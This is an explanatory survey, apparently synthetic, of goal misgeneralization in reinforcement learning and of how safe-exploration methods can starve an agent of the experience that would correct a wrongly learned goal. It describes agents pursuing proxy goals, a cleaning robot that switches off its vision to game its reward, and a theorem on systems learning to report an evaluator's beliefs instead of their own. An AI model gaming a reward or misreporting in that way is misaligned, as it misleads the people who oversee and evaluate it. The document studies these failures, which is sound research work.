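# Safe exploration and the correction of wrongly learned goals

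## How agents learn the wrong goal, and what safe exploration asks of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores the step. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, now usually a neural network, which training adjusts so that the agent collects more reward. The agent has to find out which actions are right by trying them, because nobody tells it.

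Training aims at reward over the long run, not only at the reward of the next step. The usual measure is the return, which adds up all future rewards and gives less weight to later ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and the same reward after 17 steps counts for 0.84. A discounted return therefore favours agents that get to the reward quickly.

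CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrates these terms. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left of a level with a single coin at the far right, and fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The state is the scene on the screen, the actions are moves and jumps, and the coin is the only source of reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they want, and an agent that merely memorised a few would do badly on the rest.

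An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will never discover a better one, so it must also explore. In epsilon-greedy exploration, the simplest method, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action the rest of the time. What the agent learns depends on what it explores, especially if its algorithm learns from on-policy data, meaning experience that the current policy collects. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used example of such an algorithm. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that another policy chose, including human demonstrations.

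On-policy data become less varied as the agent improves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) showed this in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end, for a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The signal appears only once, but trained agents don't need to remember it, because they take one path for green and another for purple, so their position indicates the colour. When Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, it pushed the agents from one path to the other, and they could no longer choose the correct goal. The agents had tried many routes early in training, but once they settled they hardly ever left the two paths, so their data contained almost no cases where position indicated the wrong colour.

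### The CoinRun experiment

In the original CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent that reaches the coin also reaches the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of the two an agent learns to pursue. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin gave the only reward, which was 10. Then they tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin.

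A success rate alone can hide this behaviour, because the coin often happens to lie in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

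It is less certain whether the coin attracted the agents at all. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it. Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and found, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), that making the coin invisible barely changed their rewards. In both studies, the right-hand end influenced the agents far more than the coin did.

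Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain these runs. To test which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through. PPO also trains a second component, the critic, which estimates how much return to expect from each state. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

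### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent's training reward was correct, and the agent stays capable in a new situation, but it pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues took the name from Shah and colleagues, and they credit earlier writers, including Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, with distinguishing the problem from incompetence. They ran the first experiments on it.

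The goal the agent pursues instead is called a proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reward function that rewards much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations, but radically different behaviour in some new ones. An agent's "goal" here is a description of its behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to contain a representation of the goal, let alone a desire for it.

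An agent whose capabilities fail behaves differently from one that has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, its capabilities failed, and it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot, incurred repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage than a capability failure because the agent still has the skills to pursue the wrong goal.

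Langosco and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. They compare two explanations of an observed path τ through the environment. On one, the path comes from a policy that pursues some reward function, and its probability, averaged over many candidate reward functions, is p_agt(τ). On the other, it comes from a mere mechanism that maps observations to actions with no goal behind them, and its probability is p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while, on average over its paths,

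p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to paths from a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere.

The definition has gaps. Its authors concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition sets no threshold for a low reward. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it would do the task after a little more training. Without that condition, an agent that could not reach a displaced coin even if it tried would count as having the wrong goal.

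Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision and scores very well. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing. Langosco and colleagues use this contrast to tell the two faults apart: unwanted behaviour earns a high score under a misspecified reward and a low one under goal misgeneralization. The terms are easy to confuse because writers on misspecified rewards also speak of a "proxy reward", by which they mean the reward that the designers supplied. A proxy goal, by contrast, is one the agent learned from a correct reward.

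The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the levels and left the reward alone. They trained a series of agents with different shares of levels in which the coin was placed at random. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin and went to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

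Shah and colleagues got a similar result with even less variation. They varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agents later collected coins placed anywhere.

The 2% figure does not apply to every task. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent controlling a mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is always nearby. How much variety an agent needs seems to depend on how badly the proxy goal performs in the added cases, as well as on how many there are.

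In both of these games the designers created the misleading correlation by fixing where the reward lay, but in the maze with the coloured signals the agents created it themselves by the way they moved. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same effect, also stresses this difference. The maze already contained situations that would have exposed the shortcut, but the agents had stopped visiting them.

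### Why the proxy comes first

An agent can earn full reward in training by pursuing either "get the coin" or "go right", so something other than reward must determine which goal it learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason agents often learn the proxy, "go right", is that a proxy may depend on features the network picks up more easily. Moving right doesn't require the agent to recognize a small object on the screen.

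An agent may also learn a proxy because it comes up more often than the real goal. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze collecting keys and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. In training, the agent had picked up keys more often than it opened chests, and doing so nearly always led to reward later, so keys gave the learning algorithm more to learn from. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for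 the number of offspring but produced humans who care more about food and love.

Simplicity is a limited guide to which goal an agent will learn, because designers cannot easily tell in advance what is simple for a network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study of the same kind and found that shape usually outweighed colour. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of one colour and shape, and trained some of them again on another object. The agents then chose between objects in 276 different pairs. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly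 predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

Brown and Young's results on the order of training matter most here. A preference that an agent acquired in the first round survived the second, even when the two targets had nothing in common. When the targets shared a feature, such as shape, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the new feature, colour, gained much less value than it otherwise would have. Once an agent has one explanation for the reward, it therefore learns less about others. In CoinRun, for example, if running right already accounts for all the reward, the agent has little reason to value the coin. These experiments used toy mazes, and in the runs behind this finding each training maze held only one object. The agents never had to choose between an old target and a new one, so they never lost reward by keeping the old preference. The finding therefore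 doesn't show whether a learned goal would survive experience that contradicted it.

### Safe exploration

Trial and error is harmless in a video game but may be dangerous elsewhere. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems on accidents in machine learning. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot helicopter that tries a bad manoeuvre may hit the ground, and some mistakes leave an agent in a state it cannot get out of. Epsilon-greedy exploration does nothing to avoid such outcomes, since it chooses its experiments at random. Engineers can sometimes hard-code a safeguard, such as a routine that makes the helicopter climb whenever it flies too low. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them beforehand, which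 is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

Safe exploration means learning by trial while avoiding harmful or irreversible outcomes during the learning itself. Definitions differ in how much they leave to judgement. Amodei and colleagues ask that exploratory actions not have bad consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the task as preventing an agent from ever taking an action that could lead to catastrophe. This second definition rules out such an action no matter how much the agent would learn from it.

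Amodei and colleagues list safe exploration among the problems that arise even when the designers have specified the right objective. Goal misgeneralization belongs in the same group. Exploration is a problem because some experience is too dangerous to gather, and goal misgeneralization occurs when the training experience is too uniform to teach the agent the right goal.

Three families of methods now dominate the work on keeping agents out of danger:

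- Constrained learning maximises reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, under a limit; the formal name for such a task is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
- A shield checks the agent's actions before they take effect and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, and in recent work such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it does so both while the agent learns and afterwards.
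- Pessimistic learning typically works from a recorded dataset, without new trials, and assigns low value to actions whose outcomes are uncertain or missing from the data.

All three influence which experience an agent learns from, and they select it by risk or unfamiliarity. An agent that has learned a proxy goal needs reward from situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different actions. Those situations may be unsafe or unfamiliar. Suppose that in CoinRun the only coins away from the right-hand end lay on ledges above lava, and that a safety rule kept the agent off those ledges. The agent would never touch a displaced coin, so no reward would ever favour the coin over the right-hand end. It would avoid accidents but continue to pursue the wrong goal by running right.

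## Why only contradicting experience corrects a goal

More CoinRun levels of the usual kind will not teach an agent to seek the coin instead of the right-hand end, because both goals earn full reward in them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every setting that training covers. If the two goals diverge badly in some other setting, and training can end with any agent that is optimal in the settings it covers, then training may produce an agent that stays capable in the new setting but pursues the wrong goal there.

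One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would think of it. Both policies earn full reward in training. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, so training on more code that the engineer can judge would not favor one over the other.

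Friedl and colleagues prove only that the wrong outcome is possible. A network may happen to find the intended goal easier to learn. But once an agent has learned a proxy goal, reward can correct it only if four conditions hold:

1. A distinguishing situation occurs during training, meaning one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended goal.
2. The agent tries the action that reveals the difference.
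3. The reward it receives there favours the intended goal.
4. Such evidence comes often enough to change the policy.

The original CoinRun levels don't meet condition 1, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. If the only coins placed elsewhere are on ledges that a safety rule forbids the agent to visit, the levels meet condition 1 but not condition 2.

Condition 3 depends on the designers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in distinguishing situations, but they note that in practice designers may have specified the reward badly for such rare cases. Friedl and colleagues prove a related theorem about systems that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, then every optimal system gives the answers the evaluator believes rather than the answers the system itself believes. More evidence from such an evaluator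 would strengthen the wrong goal.

Condition 4 is a matter of degree, and part of it has a precise mathematical form.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study environments that consist of many levels, such as the layouts of a maze game. Write V_R(π, θ) for the average return that policy π earns in level θ under the intended goal R, and V_P(π, θ) for its return under the proxy goal P. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

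argmax V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π, θ),

where argmax stands for the set of policies with the highest return. In such a level, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses any reward by it.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. In symbols, some π in argmax V_P(π, θ) has

V_R(π, θ) < max V_R − C.

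When C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. When C is larger, some levels are neither, because the agent does worse there by following the proxy, but by no more than C.

The definition requires only one bad policy, so a distinguishing level does not guarantee that a given agent will lose reward. Suppose two equally quick routes lead to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level and the coin lies on one of them. An agent whose only goal is to go right may take that route and collect the coin by chance. The paper's full term is therefore "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The definition also covers only whether pursuing the proxy hurts the intended goal, not the reverse, since designers have no reason to protect the proxy.

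### How a proxy-pursuing policy counts as near-optimal

Training rarely finds the best policy and usually stops at one whose average return is close to the best. The slack ε is the largest shortfall that still counts as close enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns to run from 0 to 1. In their setting, a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and this share rises to β after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

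They prove in Theorem 1 that if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. Under the intended goal, that policy's average return after deployment falls more than βC short of the best.

The proof constructs this policy. In every level it pursues the proxy optimally, and in each distinguishing level it does so in one of the ways that lose more than C. Its training return then has two parts:

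- In the non-distinguishing levels, a share 1 − α of the total, it earns exactly as much as the best policy. This follows from the definition.
- In the distinguishing levels it earns at least 0, while the best policy earns at most 1. It therefore loses at most 1 per level, which comes to at most α on average over all levels.

The total loss in training is at most α, which is no larger than ε, so the policy counts as near-optimal. After deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss exceeds βC.

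Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, that training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, and that all levels after deployment are distinguishing with C at 0.5. A policy could then score within 0.01 of the best in training and lose more than half of the maximum return after deployment, and the designers could see almost no sign of the problem in its training score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that the usual objective, maximum average return, allows the wrong goal. They deliberately leave out which goals a network learns more easily, so the theorem does not predict that training will find this policy. A policy that loses more than C in every distinguishing level has an average training loss above αC, so it no longer counts as near-optimal once αC reaches ε. Designers can therefore rule it out by training closer to the optimum (lowering ε), raising the share of distinguishing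 levels (α), or increasing the return that the mistake loses in those levels (C).

### A worked example with 1,000 levels

Some safety rules lower the share of levels that can teach the agent anything. For example, an agent might train on 1,000 CoinRun levels in which reaching the coin gives a reward of 10. The coin is on the agent's rightward route in 980 levels and off it in the other 20. In 15 of those 20, a safety rule prevents the agent from reaching the coin.

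Without the rule, the best policy collects every coin and averages 10, while an agent that only goes right collects 980 coins and averages 9.8. With the rule, the best permitted policy misses 15 coins and averages 9.85. The agent that only goes right already missed those coins, so it still averages 9.8. The rule therefore cuts the advantage of the intended goal from 0.2 to 0.05.

Suppose also that the agent, when exploring, finds a reachable off-route coin one time in ten. If it plays each level once, it collects an average of 2 of these coins without the rule and 0.5 with it.

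| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Off-route coins within reach | 20 | 5 |
| Average return of the best permitted policy | 10 | 9.85 |
| Average return of "go right" | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Advantage of the intended goal | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Rewarded contradictions per 1,000 episodes | 2 | 0.5 |

Theorem 1 is why the smaller advantage matters. Suppose training stops once a policy comes within 0.1 of the best average. The rule lowers the average a policy needs from 9.9, which "go right" misses, to 9.75, which it meets.

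The 15 barred levels still appear with a visible coin, but they are no longer distinguishing levels for this agent, because every permitted policy, including running right, earns 0 in them. The share of distinguishing levels has fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

The chance that the agent finds no off-route coin in one pass through the 1,000 levels, and so gets no contradicting evidence, also rises from about 12% to 59%. It still collects 980 coins by going right, so there are on average 1,960 confirmations for each contradiction, up from 490. The rate of one in ten may be too high for late training, since on-policy agents wander less as they improve.

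In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had tested smaller non-zero shares. In their own maze games, ordinary training needed about 10% in two cases and about 1% in the third. A rule that cuts the share from 2% to 0.5% could therefore change which goal an agent learns, although the threshold for any new task is unknown.

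### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

Contradictions would be scarce even without safety rules, because an agent's own choices determine what it experiences. An agent that overestimates an action will take it, receive less than it expected and lower its estimate. But if it underestimates an action, it avoids that action, so the mistake remains.

Psychologists and economists call a version of this the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March described in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even when the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it completely.

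In his main example, an option has an average payoff of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average of the two payoffs is positive, it tries the option ten more times, and if the average is negative, only once more. It then averages all the payoffs. The expected value of this final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one.

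The bias arises because good and bad starts are equally common, but a bad start is averaged over fewer trials and so shifts the final estimate more. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 has a total of 2 and goes on to complete 12 trials. Later payoffs average 0, so its final estimate is 1/6 on average. A learner whose first two payoffs average −1 has a total of −2 and completes only 3 trials, so its final estimate is −2/3 on average.

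The bias grows as the payoffs become more variable. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected result is −0.705. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough. A learner that takes more samples after a bad start than after a good one overrates the option instead.

Accounting for sample size does not fully remove the effect. Denrell also considers learners that know how average payoffs vary from option to option and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their beliefs are correct on average, but about 53% of them end up rating their option below the typical one, and about 58% do so when the payoffs are noisier. The low ratings outnumber the high ones but tend to be less extreme, because they are based on fewer samples.

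A low starting estimate can hide the better option forever, even when rewards aren't random. *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and two actions. The left action always gives a reward of 0.1 and the right action always gives 1. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, choosing at random in a tie. Half the time, it chooses left first. The estimate for left then rises above 0 while the estimate for right stays at 0, so the agent picks left in every later round and gets 0.9 less than it could each time. It never discovers this because the reward of 0.1 was higher than its estimate, which gave it no reason to try the right action.

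Low starting estimates are common in practice. Neural networks typically begin with estimates near zero, which is the lowest possible value in any task without negative rewards. Starting the network with high estimates doesn't solve the problem, because training on some actions soon changes the estimates for untried ones in unpredictable ways. Rashid and colleagues instead add a bonus outside the network. An action with estimate Q that the agent has tried N times gets the score

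Q + B / (N + 1)ᴹ,

where B sets the size of the bonus and M how fast it shrinks. With B and M both equal to 1, the left action scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 after one trial and the untried right action scores 1. The agent tries the right action next and stays with it. The bonus makes unfamiliar actions attractive, which is the reverse of what a pessimistic method does.

### When acting on an error does not remove it

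Even an overestimate does not always correct itself when the agent acts on it. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) compares two kinds of learning task. In a bandit, the agent chooses an option and sees its full reward at once. It tends to choose options it overrates, so it sees their actual rewards and adjusts its estimates. Kumar and colleagues call this corrective feedback.

Q-learning, a method for tasks with many steps, estimates the long-run return of each action in each state, and it usually has no true return to compare the estimate with. It moves each estimate towards a target,

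r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, s′. If the estimate for s′ is wrong, so is the target. The agent can then return to the earlier state any number of times without removing the error there.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree of seven states. Each attempt starts at the top, moves left or right twice and collects a reward only at the bottom. The agent visits the top state on every attempt but each bottom state much less often, so the estimates for the bottom states receive the fewest updates, even though all the other estimates depend on them. The network also treats some states as alike, so an update to one can spoil a correct estimate for another.

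They prove that in a family of such problems with 2ᴴ states, the number of training rounds Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with H, the depth of the problem. This holds even when the data include every possible transition, so the difficulty lies in how often the algorithm trains on each one. Their remedy, DisCor, gives more weight to transitions whose targets are probably accurate. On a set of robotic manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm.

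These errors concern how much reward an action leads to, not which goal the agent pursues, but they are relevant to condition 4. An off-route coin is similar to a bottom state of the tree because its reward comes at the end of a detour that the agent rarely makes, and the decision to leave the usual route depends on estimates for the detour's later steps. An agent may therefore reach such a coin occasionally and still not learn to leave its route for it. PPO, the algorithm used in the main CoinRun experiments, is probably less prone to this problem than Q-learning because it also uses observed returns.

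### Why a proxy that pays well goes unquestioned

In the hot stove effect, Denrell's learner gives up on an option after a bad experience, but in goal misgeneralization, an agent with a proxy goal may never have had one. It expects about 9.8 from going right and gets about 9.8. Because its estimate for the action it takes is accurate, it gets no disappointing result that would prompt it to try something else.

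Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out exactly when a learner that never explores on purpose can get stuck like this. The learner knows a list of possible reward models, each of which assigns an average payoff to every option. In each round it picks the model that best fits its data and takes the option that this model rates highest. Slivkins and colleagues define a decoy as a false model whose favourite option is not really the best but pays exactly what the model predicts:

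f_decoy(a) = f_true(a) < f_true(a*),

where a is the decoy's favourite option and a* the truly best one.

For example, suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.8 and option B gives 1, but a false model predicts 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. A learner that adopts the false model after an unlucky sample of B will choose A. It will get 0.8 on average, as predicted, and every further trial of A will fit the false model as well as the true one.

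Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a learner that starts with one noisy sample of each option has some chance, possibly very small, of forever choosing the option that is best according to the decoy. If no decoy exists, the learner's total loss compared with always choosing the best option grows only logarithmically with time. The result extends to reinforcement learning in episodes, where a decoy must correctly predict the reward and everything else the agent observes while following the decoy's policy.

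In the 1,000-level example, the agent's experience contradicts the simple belief that reaching the right-hand end always gives reward, because in 20 levels the agent reaches the end and gets none. But this doesn't show the agent that touching the coin would have given reward. Its experience fits equally well with a slightly different belief, that reaching the end gives reward when a coin lies on the way and that nothing gives reward in the remaining levels. In the 15 barred levels, this belief is true of every action the agent is allowed to take. The agent could refute it only by touching an off-route coin.

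A model that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents shows how learning can stop once a goal pays well. The model reduces each agent to a few numbers for how much it values colours and shapes. If a maze contains only the target object, the size of each training update is proportional to

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)),

where v is the agent's current value for the target, σ(v) is the probability that it goes there, and τ is a constant that keeps v from growing without limit. At v = 0 the agent reaches the target half the time, and the product of the last two factors is 0.25. At v = 5 it succeeds in more than 99% of cases, and the product has fallen to about 0.007. The update does not depend on why the agent values the target. If its colour alone already makes the agent go there, training adds little value to its shape.

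If the maze also contains an unrewarded object, training lowers the value of that object's features too, which is the kind of correction an agent with a proxy goal needs. But the model's equations multiply the whole update by the probability that the agent chooses the target. If we ignore τ and assume that the agent always goes to one object or the other, an agent that picks the target 1% of the time gets an update about 25 times smaller than one that picks it half the time, even though it makes the wrong choice almost twice as often.

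These equations describe a simplified model of the networks, but the model predicted behaviour fairly well. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without a second object, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with one. Its error was less than half that of uniform guessing. In such a model, a safety rule that keeps the agent from ever reaching the target reduces the update to zero.

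## Cost limits and certified safe regions

A safety method may cut an agent off from corrective evidence, the reward the agent could receive in distinguishing situations, depending on how the method defines safety. Some methods limit the average harm an agent may cause, so the agent can still take occasional risks. Others let the agent try only states or settings that they have already certified as safe.

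### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), every step returns a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the task as

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average, J_c(π) is the corresponding total of costs, and d is the cost limit.

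A common way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian merges the two totals into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is zero or positive and sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the policy costs more than d, λ rises and the agent becomes more careful. When the policy costs less than d, λ falls, and at zero the agent takes no account of cost.

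A limit of this kind does not forbid any particular state. Suppose that a CoinRun coin worth 10 lies on a ledge above lava, that an agent jumping for it falls in 30% of its attempts, and that each fall has a cost of 1. If we ignore discounting, an attempt brings an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 0.3, so it is worthwhile as long as the penalty per unit of cost is below 7/0.3, or about 23. But the agent can only make this calculation if it knows what the coin is worth. An agent that has learned to run right expects only cost from the ledge, so it stays away at any penalty above zero. The limit would let it gather some corrective evidence, but the agent has no reason to do so.

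Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) point out in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* that a policy can meet a limit on summed costs and still pass through forbidden states, because good steps make up for bad ones. They therefore train a safety policy on the worst value along a path instead of the sum. They also tried letting the multiplier change during training, but this made training too unstable, so they fixed it at 100.

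### Meeting the limit during training

The multiplier rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so an agent trained this way typically causes too much harm at first and becomes safe later. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) states that most work on CMDPs guarantees safety only after the policy has converged, or only on average.

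This weakness can help correct an agent with a proxy goal. The agent visits risky states during training, and if one of them contains a displaced coin, it may touch the coin and receive the reward. In a simulator, these visits harm nobody. But they become rarer as the penalty on cost rises, so most of the corrective evidence would come early, and an on-policy agent might get little of it later.

Safe exploration in the strict sense requires the agent to respect the limit in every training episode. Wendl and colleagues designed an algorithm called SOOPER to do this. It starts with a prior policy, a cautious policy that the designers have trained in a simulator or from recorded data. A second policy explores, and before each of its actions the algorithm calculates

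cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and then hands control to the prior policy. If the sum reaches d, the prior policy takes over at once. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, provided that the environment is smooth enough and the prior policy is indeed safe.

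Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the prior policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on every task and performed at least as well as any other method that also did so. The comparison included two ordinary CMDP solvers, which offer no safety guarantee during learning. The team then used SOOPER to train a remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car met the safety limit throughout and eventually earned roughly twice the reward of its prior policy.

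The explorer in SOOPER can go where the prior policy would not, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode from there within the cost limit. How much of the environment the agent sees therefore depends on where the prior policy can be relied on to do this.

### How an algorithm certifies new settings

Another family of methods keeps an explicit list of what is safe and tries nothing else. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the general scheme. An engineer wants to tune a machine whose performance f(x) and safety s(x) both depend on a setting x in an unknown way. A setting is safe if s(x) is at least 0. The procedure has four steps:

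1. The engineer supplies a starting safe set, which may contain just one setting.
2. The algorithm tries a setting from the safe set and measures its performance and safety. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses all the measurements so far to give each setting an estimated safety μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It assumes that similar settings have similar results, so one measurement also carries information about its neighbours.
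3. The algorithm adds every setting that would be safe even on a pessimistic reading of the data, meaning that μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0. The number β sets how pessimistic the reading is.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the larger set until it can add nothing more.

The result is the largest reachable safe set, which contains every setting that the algorithm can connect to the starting set by a chain of certified steps. Bottero and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm generally cannot find the best safe setting overall without ever trying an unsafe one, so they define its target as the best setting in that set.

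SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known algorithm of this type. In each round, it identifies the settings in its safe set that might be the best, along with the "expanders", whose measurement might allow it to certify new settings as safe. It then tries whichever of these has the most uncertain outcome.

*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) used SafeOpt to suppress damaging pressure oscillations in gas-turbine combustors. It first demonstrated the algorithm on two artificial problems, each with a single setting to adjust and a score to minimize. In one, the setting ranged from 0 to 10, and the algorithm started near a local minimum that was not the lowest point. It explored for the first 10 rounds, and after about 20 it was testing settings around the true minimum. A method that only followed the slope downhill would have stayed at the local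 minimum.

In the other problem, p ranged from 0 to 16 and was safe in two separate regions, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the lower region and found the best setting there, which is near p = 7.5 and scores about 101 by the formula that Dharmaputra and colleagues give (lower scores are better). The best setting overall is near p = 14 and scores about −155. SafeOpt never reached it, although it is also safe. Small steps would have taken the algorithm through the unsafe settings between 9 and 12.5, and measurements below 9 gave it too little information about settings above 12.5. More rounds would not have helped. Dharmaputra and colleagues note that the algorithm could have found the better setting if the starting set had included a few points near it.

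### Trying uncertified settings with a backup

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across such gaps. SafeOpt treats each trial as a single event that is either safe or not. But a robot takes time to fall over, and a controller that is watching it can step in before it does. GoSafe makes use of this in three stages:

- It runs SafeOpt in the region where it starts.
- It then tries safe settings from different starting positions of the robot, to learn from which positions each setting can keep the robot safe. These settings later serve as backups.
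- It tries settings from anywhere in the range, including uncertified ones. If the robot comes to the edge of the positions that the backups can handle, a backup takes over.

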